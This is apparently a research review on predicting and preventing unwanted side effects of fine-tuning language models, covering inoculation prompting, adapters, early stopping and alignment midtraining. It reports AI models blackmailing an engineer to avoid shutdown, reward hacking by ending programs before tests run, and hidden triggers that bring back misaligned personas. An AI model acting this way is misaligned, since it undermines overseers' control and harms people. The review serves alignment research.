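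Such a control is necessary because preferences can change during any training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained student models on data from teachers without any special preference and found that the students' animal preferences still rose and fell irregularly. The strongest initial preferences fluctuated most. A student's new liking for owls is therefore weak evidence of a hidden trait until researchers compare that student with one trained on an ordinary teacher's data.

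### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

A forecaster can also look at how the untrained model represents the data. Projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with a persona vector, the steering vector for a character trait. The untrained model answers every prompt in the training data. A program then runs the model on both its own answers and the training answers, and computes

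projection difference = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

Here a_data is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the training answer, and a_own is the same average for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A positive result means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers, so training on them should strengthen the trait.

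Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers and the flattery direction is (1, 0). If activations average (3, 2) on the training answers and (1, 5) on the model's own answers, the projection difference is 3 − 1 = 2. If the model's own answers average (3, 5) instead, the difference is 3 − 3 = 0, because the model already flatters users as much as the training data does and has little flattery left to learn. A filter that scored only the training data would give both cases the same score.

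Lambert notes that the same calculation can flag individual training examples, including some that text-based filters miss. However, it covers only traits for which someone has made a vector. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) also found a case where a similar measure failed to predict the size of the effect.

Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of training answers. To produce the first set, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. To produce the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They left these instructions out of the training data. For 11 of the 12 events, training on the first set caused more misalignment than training on the second.

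Two filters that read the text, a safety classifier and an LLM judge, flagged at most 2.2% and 1.2% of the examples in either false dataset, although both flagged most of the examples in openly harmful datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then compared the false datasets with matching true ones along eight persona vectors. Both false datasets scored higher for traits such as dishonesty, so the vectors detected falsehood. But the two scored about the same, so their scores didn't predict that one would do more damage.

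The model's own beliefs may be a better guide. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became afterwards, with a correlation above 0.8 in each subject on one set of test questions. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. A developer can measure disbelief before training, but five levels per subject give few data points for estimating a correlation. For the 12 events, the researchers instead used how strongly the model still believed the true version after training, which a developer can't measure in advance.

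### Feeding a summary of the data into the untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a forecasting task called Data2Behavior and a method for it that doesn't require naming a trait direction first. A program runs the untrained model on the n training examples and saves the residual stream at the last token of each one. It averages these activations, separately for each layer:

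m = (h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ) / n

The program then asks the untrained model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and adds the average to its activations as it answers:

h' = h + αm

The share of answers that contain "panda" is the forecast of how often the trained model will output it. The method is activation steering with a vector, m, made from the training data. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, m is a single average rather than a difference, so it also includes features that most text shares.

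Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets with a hidden preference for one animal, politician or place. People and language models had removed any example that seemed related to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect it in the remaining examples. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in percent.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
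|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but greatly understated the effect. A forecast for pandas on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also much too low, at 23.2% compared with 63.4% after training. Ong and colleagues had similar difficulty predicting the size of steering's side effects.

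The forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also made the model almost stop naming New York (a rate of 0.8%). The biased data may therefore have pushed the model slightly towards New York while fine-tuning in general pushed it strongly away. The forecast adds the data's average activation to an unchanged model, so it cannot reveal a shift caused by fine-tuning itself.

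The method is much faster than training. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519. It also needs few examples. With four from the Reagan data, it predicted an increase from 9.4% to 15.6% at a strength of 1.

However, a serious weakness of the method is that its forecast depends on the strength α. With the same four examples, the forecast was 17.6% at a strength of 2 and zero at 3, where the model's text became incoherent. Wang and colleagues reported the best result from strengths between 0 and 8, but a developer who has not yet trained the model has no outcome to compare the forecasts with, so cannot choose the strength this way. The published figures therefore probably overstate how accurate the method would be in practice. The datasets also contained only biased examples, and a few biased examples among many ordinary ones would have less influence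 on the average.

### Changes that almost any training causes

A forecast can look accurate because it predicts changes that have little to do with the dataset. Hunter and colleagues predicted the effect of training each trait from the average effect of training all the others. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes, compared with 0.35 for Claude's predictions, even though they used no information about the trait being trained. In Qwen3.5-9B, the change shared across traits moved the model towards its state before assistant training.

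Nadaf found a similar pattern in emergent misalignment. He used the model's gradients before training to estimate how one training step would change its preference between harmful and harmless answers to each test question. The estimates correlated at about 0.8 with the changes after real training, as strongly after 20 steps as after 375. But estimates based on one dataset predicted the effects of training on another nearly as well, because the calculation mostly identified questions on which the model was easy to change.

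This kind of forecast can still tell a developer where to test. Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training data serves the same purpose and requires only the untrained model and the prompts. Zhang and colleagues' formula for predicting misalignment from a prompt's activations is less convenient because they had to fit it to the answers of an already fine-tuned model. A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know how their effects will differ, so a forecasting method should have to predict better than an assumption of general drift.

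### Trial runs

Trying a change on a smaller scale often predicts its side effects better than examining the data does. Hunter and colleagues got their best predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.71, from the effects of the same training on other models. Instructing the same model to show the trait gave a correlation of 0.58. That is no better than the prediction from general drift, but this method requires no training.

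Results from other models are not always so informative. In *Alignment Forecasting*, language models were shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, but their forecasts were still worse than the fitted formula's. The forecasting models may have used this information poorly, or the more capable models whose behavior they were predicting may have responded differently to the data.

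Trial runs predict very well whether fine-tuning will improve a test score. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset by features such as its size and share of near-duplicates, then trains the model for 100 steps and records how steadily the loss falls. A program trained on earlier runs uses these measurements to predict the fine-tuned model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge. In 370 new runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the true score. Without the 100-step trial run, the typical error was 3.50 points.

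In the main example, a developer who completed only the runs with a predicted score of at least 55% would save 58.4% of the computation and keep 94.5% of the successful runs. The measurements can also help developers identify what to fix. One run was heading for a score of 20.2% because of unstable training and repetitive data. After Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and removed duplicates and outliers, it reached 48.7%.

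This accuracy depends on having many earlier runs to learn from. The main predictor used over 1,300 runs on the same model. For a Llama model with 400 runs, the typical error was 5.02 points. An exam score is also a single quantity the developer chooses in advance, but a side effect may appear in a behaviour nobody thought to measure. Luo and colleagues warn against using their method as a safety filter.

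### Tracing a side effect back to the data

If training causes a side effect that researchers did not predict, data attribution can help find its source by estimating how much each training example contributed to the behaviour. Researchers can check these estimates by removing the examples with the highest scores and retraining the model, which should weaken the behaviour. Removing the examples with the lowest scores should strengthen it. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses this check to compare attribution with projection difference on several datasets known to cause misalignment.

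*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) found that some harmful examples contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. Filtering the data by attribution score could make the misalignment substantially stronger or weaker. Scoring how harmful each example looked, which requires no access to the model's internals, also identified influential examples. When the advice is openly bad, reading the data before training may therefore identify many of the influential examples that attribution finds afterwards.

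Attribution should be more useful for data that looks harmless, because reading such data gives few clues about its side effects. But Paulo and colleagues found that attribution scores worked best for the model used to compute them, so a developer who cleans a dataset for one model may need to repeat the work for the next.

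## Can a model learn one thing from its data and not another?

Filtering removes whole training examples, so it helps little when nearly every example shows both a trait the developer wants and one they don't. For instance, sample code might be well documented but insecure. Researchers have found several ways to train on such data and keep mainly the wanted trait. Most of these methods weaken the wanted trait in some cases, and the unwanted one can return in contexts that ordinary tests don't cover.

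### Spanish in capital letters

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the answers to school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. A developer might want only the capitals, but every training answer has both.

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers as they are and adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish." The developer removes this prompt after training. After GPT-4.1 trained this way on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

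Inoculating against one trait can also weaken the trait the model is meant to learn. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish weakened the habit of writing in capitals. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, inoculated against Spanish, wrote capitalised English in 35% of its answers under a standard assistant prompt, but in 75% when the prompt also included an instruction to be concise. When the same model was instead inoculated against capitals, it wrote uncapitalised Spanish in at least 96% of its answers under both prompts.

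The method also reduces side effects that don't appear in the training data. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, and those trained on insecure code did about as well on general knowledge as models trained without the prompt.

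### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The arithmetic of a single training step shows how this could work. Training raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the correct token is "GATO" (Spanish for "cat", in capitals), and the model gives a probability of 0.97 to the form it expects and 0.01 to each of the other three. The pushes on the four logits are:

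| System prompt in training | cat | gato | CAT | GATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.97 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | −0.01 | −0.97 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

Without the prompt, the pushes on the two Spanish words total 0.98, as do those on the two capitalised words. With the prompt, the total for Spanish falls to 0.02 and the total for capitals stays at 0.98, so the model learns almost nothing about Spanish from training.

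If this explanation is right, a prompt should work only when the model already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a Qwen model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. In a similar experiment with capitals, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

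Other results fit less well. The prompt "You are evil" prevented much less misalignment than "You are malicious", although they mean nearly the same thing. In an experiment on subliminal learning, training on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. A prompt's wording seems to matter as well as its meaning, so developers have to test a prompt before relying on it.

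### When the unwanted trait comes back

A model can also fit inoculated data by learning to show the unwanted trait only when something like the training prompt is present. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens. The paper defines conditional misalignment as broad bad behaviour that appears only when the input resembles the training context.

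In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a test question asked for that format and for the model's name, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler". They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of ten runs, the model called itself Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without the prompt. When tested with it, the model did so close to 100% of the time across the nine runs in which inoculation had worked.

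The prompt alone doesn't explain this, because the same set of test prompts had no consistent effect on models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought back the Hitler persona in many answers. Inoculation had a much smaller effect on general misalignment, which occurred at a rate of 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was restored. With a different inoculation prompt, the Hitler persona disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

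Other remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code worked better, with 0.41% of answers misaligned under the same system prompt. The version of the insecure code written for a security course had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

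These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's experience. The company reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its reinforcement learning, and it has begun using the method to train Claude. But Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt. Its models also learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both reduce misalignment. They used an inoculation prompt while training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked about other subjects with the same prompt in place. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 18.4% of the time after training on another model's answers, but 3.1% when the answers included reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from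 the same answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the drop.

A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the model with the training prompt, its opposite and loosely similar prompts.

### Inoculating only part of the data

If every training example asks for the unwanted trait, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks for it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose stratified inoculation, which uses the inoculation prompt on all examples except a small set of clean ones that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The researchers paired the clean examples with varied prompts, including irrelevant facts and instructions to reject the unwanted trait. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the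 training.

The table gives average scores out of 100. Leakage is the score for the unwanted trait under prompts that don't ask for it.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted: no inoculation | Wanted: all inoculated | Wanted: stratified | Leakage: all inoculated | Leakage: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 99.5 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| French / capital letters | 32.0 | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
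| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 83.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 84.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 89.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Advice for different cases / dangerous medical advice | 84.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Stratified inoculation leaked less than inoculating every example in all six cases, and it usually kept more of the wanted trait. The exception was technical terms, where the wanted trait was 7.8 points lower. Stratified inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. After training on medical advice, the misalignment rate was 59.9% without inoculation, 29.3% with every example inoculated and 10.6% with the stratified method. For financial advice, the rates were 76.0%, 28.5% and 12.6%, but only about 36% of the stratified model's answers were coherent enough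 to count.

A developer with clean examples could also train on those alone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this with the same number of training steps. The resulting model kept 91% of the wanted trait, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation, where 100% is the result of training on a full-sized clean dataset. It also leaked less. But in the financial case, 287 of its 600 answers were too garbled to score, probably because it had seen the same few examples about 20 times. The mixed examples therefore seem worth keeping.

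Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one substantially increased leakage, but inoculating a clean example did little harm. The model can also still produce the unwanted trait when prompted. In the French case, the original inoculation prompt produced text that was about 91% capitals.

### Training away the trigger

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of an input. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used it to repair inoculated models. They collected each model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with it.

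The tests used three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, trained on narrow harmful datasets. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under the restored prompt, and also fell under paraphrases and indirect versions of it. The evidence for complete removal is limited because each test used only 40 answers and could easily have missed a rate of a few percent.

Scores on general knowledge and conversation hardly changed, but those tests don't measure whether a model keeps a useful skill it learned from the inoculated data. Consistency training can also have side effects. In a separate experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10, but attempts to make it comply with harmful requests succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. The model had apparently learned to keep helping under pressure,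 even when it should have refused.

### Supplying the trait inside the model

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait through the activations or the weights instead of a prompt. Preventative steering adds a steering vector for the trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the first of an activation's two numbers represents flattery, the model normally produces 1, and matching the training answers requires 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 2. If the developer adds the vector (2, 0) during training, the weights don't need to supply the extra 2, and the model returns to 1 when the vector is removed.

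Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the unwanted concept's directions from the activations throughout training, using the same operation Nadaf applied to the persona subspace. In the example, the first number would stay at zero, so the model could not fit the data by increasing flattery.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, supply the trait with a LoRA. They first train an adapter to show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it while a second adapter learns from the mixed data:

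weights during training = W + (frozen unwanted-trait adapter) + (new adapter)

weights after training = W + (new adapter)

They compared the methods on nine pairs of traits. On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A second version, which learns when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version, which also adjusts the new adapter's strength, kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering. Concept ablation had a worse trade-off than the adapters. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error were wide and the best method varied between pairs.

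Concept ablation has done better elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an earlier study in which it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models, but they note that it required a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features. The choice of wanted trait may also explain some of the difference. In many tests of emergent misalignment, the wanted behaviour is narrow, so a method that limits all generalisation looks good. Riché and colleagues chose wanted traits that should carry over to new subjects, and a KL penalty, which limits changes of every kind, performed worst in their comparison.

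Inoculation adapters have a clear advantage over inoculation prompting when no prompt can produce the unwanted trait. In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that the model could not use when told to. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training answers contained no unencoded French.

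The basic adapter also left no new triggers in three settings where inoculation prompting left some. An automated search for triggers from the adapter in two of these settings also found none. The version of the adapter that kept the most of the wanted trait left several triggers, though they were weaker than those from prompting.

### Stopping earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether a developer can avoid emergent misalignment by training less. They fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice and saved copies during training. Significant misalignment appeared in seven runs, and only two models showed it both times. For each of these seven runs, they looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code.

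On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task, which was writing insecure code. Five of the seven runs were above 90%, and the other two were at 75% and 87%. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93.3% of the task by step 8 of 40, just before its misalignment rose sharply. A copy without a significant difference could still be slightly misaligned, so "safe" here means that the test showed no clear problem.

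Reckless medical advice was an exception, because training on it made all 12 models misaligned, on average after they had learned only 38.6% of the task. No model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This is unsurprising, since bad medical advice is much closer to the test questions about harm and safety than insecure code is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues similarly found no learning-rate schedule that separated risky financial advice from broader misalignment. Early stopping was more useful against general untruthfulness, which it prevented in four of six medical cases while the model still learned at least 90% of the task.

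The researchers couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping may also leave a model conditionally misaligned. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen model with 235 billion weights behaved much like the fully trained version, but an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the same model trained on secure code.

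## Can earlier training decide how later training generalises?

Inoculation prompts and adapters act while a model learns from mixed data, so the developer has to know which data is mixed. Developers can instead train the model beforehand on documents about how it should behave and why. These documents can determine which lesson the model learns from later examples that fit more than one. But a few contrary examples can outweigh them, and in one experiment, documents intended to prevent a side effect made it worse.

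Researchers usually add such documents in midtraining, which comes after the main pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. In model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, the documents describe the behaviour the developer wants, and later fine-tuning shows examples of it. *Shallow Beliefs* recounts that Li and colleagues used documents to link unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model on one trait then brought out the other.

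### When the examples fit two motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on models with up to 110 billion weights. The model acts as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages. One model was first trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which shares work out among qualified crews. Another was trained on documents about clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

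At the largest model size, the first model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two motives conflicted, while the second chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Both were trained on the same later examples, so the earlier documents must have caused the difference.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Despite 190 million tokens of midtraining, the first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In the first model's modified training set, always following the charter would get 2% of the examples wrong, while always choosing the cheapest crew would get them all right. The midtraining documents had their full effect only when all the examples fit both motives, and real training data will often contain a few examples that favour an unwanted motive.

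After training on the contrary examples, the model's answers still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-weight Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. This is a problem for developers who hope to use documents to teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. However, Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect AI companies to have more effective methods.

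### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic reports better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training, mostly ordinary chats, didn't cover such situations, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of AIs, partly through science fiction. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude.

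The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. They then fine-tuned it on general chat transcripts. With a large set of these documents and stories, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

They also compared several kinds of chat data, using three honeypot tests in which Claude could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

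Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well. This data also produced the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour, which suggests that learning to reason about ethics generalises better than learning to avoid particular acts. The quality of the replies also mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the honeypot rate was 19%. The rewritten replies may have been better in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

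The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Documents that approved of cheating

Models that learn to reward hack, or exploit flawed tests in reinforcement learning, can become misaligned in other ways. An inoculation prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny asked whether documents with the same message could protect a model in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws.

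The model's answers agreed with this view in every kind of belief test, and it rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Jose and Stastny then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Honest solutions would fail, but the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

The misalignment score was the average of ten measures, including how often the model resorted to blackmail or framed a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without having read the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs. Models that had read them scored 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, and their average was higher on every measure. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

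Training on the documents had already made the model somewhat misaligned before reinforcement learning, mainly on the blackmail test. But the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out. The models trained on the documents also started cheating sooner. This probably doesn't explain their higher misalignment scores, because both groups ended up cheating almost every time, and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

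### Adding an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny also wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. Training on these documents or reinforcement learning alone had little effect on how often the model gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions, but combining the two made such answers substantially more common. The researchers conclude that training on documents can add a new association that carries through later training but, at the scale they tested, cannot override one from pretraining, such as the association between cheating and bad behaviour.

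In a related negative result, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment. But the distinction between adding and overriding is blurry, because the documents that approved of cheating also added an association between cheating and helping developers. The two sets of documents also differed in size, in subject, and in whether they were meant to increase a trait or prevent one.

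Another possible explanation, as Jose and Stastny suggest, is that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment by discussing the two together, much as documents that label a claim false can still make a model believe it. More documents, or documents about the specific exploits, might have worked better.

The training may also have damaged the model's earlier assistant training, as Nutter and colleagues found with other synthetic documents. Training a copy on the same number of unrelated documents would help test this. To test the distinction, researchers could use one set of documents to create associations of varying strength, then try to break them with another set. If the distinction is right, the weakest associations should be the easiest to break.

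### A word with no earlier meaning

A developer could avoid competing with existing associations by inventing a word that has none. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a Nemotron model with 120 billion weights. The researchers trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AIs may behave unsafely, for research, in the mode marked by this token, but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

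The model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, did about as well on the broader tests, and preserved some writing styles better.

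Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the documents taught about safety. Documents that described the special mode as one where the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though by less.

The new token did not reliably confine the bad behaviour. When the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, the rate of risky advice rose to 51%, about as high as without the documents. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43%. None of these prompts had produced risky advice before the fine-tuning, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have missed the problem.

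The method was also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with too many documents, the examples of bad behaviour may become more prominent than the rule confining that behaviour to the special mode. The same recipe did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion weights.

### Behaviours that documents tie together

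Documents can also create side effects that appear only after later training. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Couplings*) wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. A model trained on these documents and an equal amount of web text showed neither behaviour. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that explained science like a rubber duck, it also started discouraging human friendships.

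Across the three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93% of answers, but the same fine-tuning without the documents did not produce it. The link was also fairly specific, since the second behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers when the researchers fine-tuned a model on a similar behaviour the documents did not describe, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse.

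Links could chain across sets of documents. A second set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates, without mentioning rubber ducks. After training on both sets, a model fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck style also recommended whisky. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, as percentages of answers.

| First behaviour / second behaviour | Second, when prompted for the first | Third, after fine-tuning on the first | First, after fine-tuning on the second |
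|---|---|---|---|
| Liking owls / liking acacia trees | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Interest in quantum mechanics / wanting to conquer humanity | 47 | 71 | 97 |
| Rubber-duck style / discouraging friendships | 45 | 64 | 0 |

The zero in the last row shows that a link can work in only one direction. One possible reason is that the answers discouraging friendships were in a serious style, so training on them may have worked against the rubber-duck voice.

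These side effects would be hard to predict from the fine-tuning data, which contains only the first behaviour. A developer can get a better warning by prompting the model for that behaviour before fine-tuning and checking what else appears. Such prompting brought out the second behaviour in about half of the model's answers, but never in a model that had not been trained on the documents. A developer who knows the unwanted behaviour can also remove it before fine-tuning. Unlearning it with NPO kept it from appearing afterwards in all three cases.

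The documents made up half of the training text and stated explicitly that the behaviours went together. Ordinary pretraining data may create weaker links between behaviours.

### Do the effects last?

Tice and colleagues found that documents added during pretraining still affected models with 6.9 billion weights after assistant training. The documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations and made up about 1% of the training data. Before assistant training, they reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. After identical assistant training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share was 9% with the documents and 34% without. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout.

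The effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents from the same collection, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents still affected its answers to the two-option questions, but had no consistent effect when it acted as an agent. In chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs usually helped about as much as documents about well-behaved ones, so the benefit may have come from making the model more aware of alignment as a subject. OpenAI left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the results could differ in a finished product.

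The type of later training matters too. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model with reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, the documents' effect on whether the model followed the charter fell from 34% to 8%. In a version that reasoned before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Even unrelated training can weaken the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained two versions of a small Llama assistant to show compassion for animals. The version trained on documents scored 77% on their test and the version trained on questions and answers scored 40%, but the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After further training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples, the two versions scored about the same. The effect may have lasted for Tice and colleagues because they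 started before assistant training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a finished assistant.

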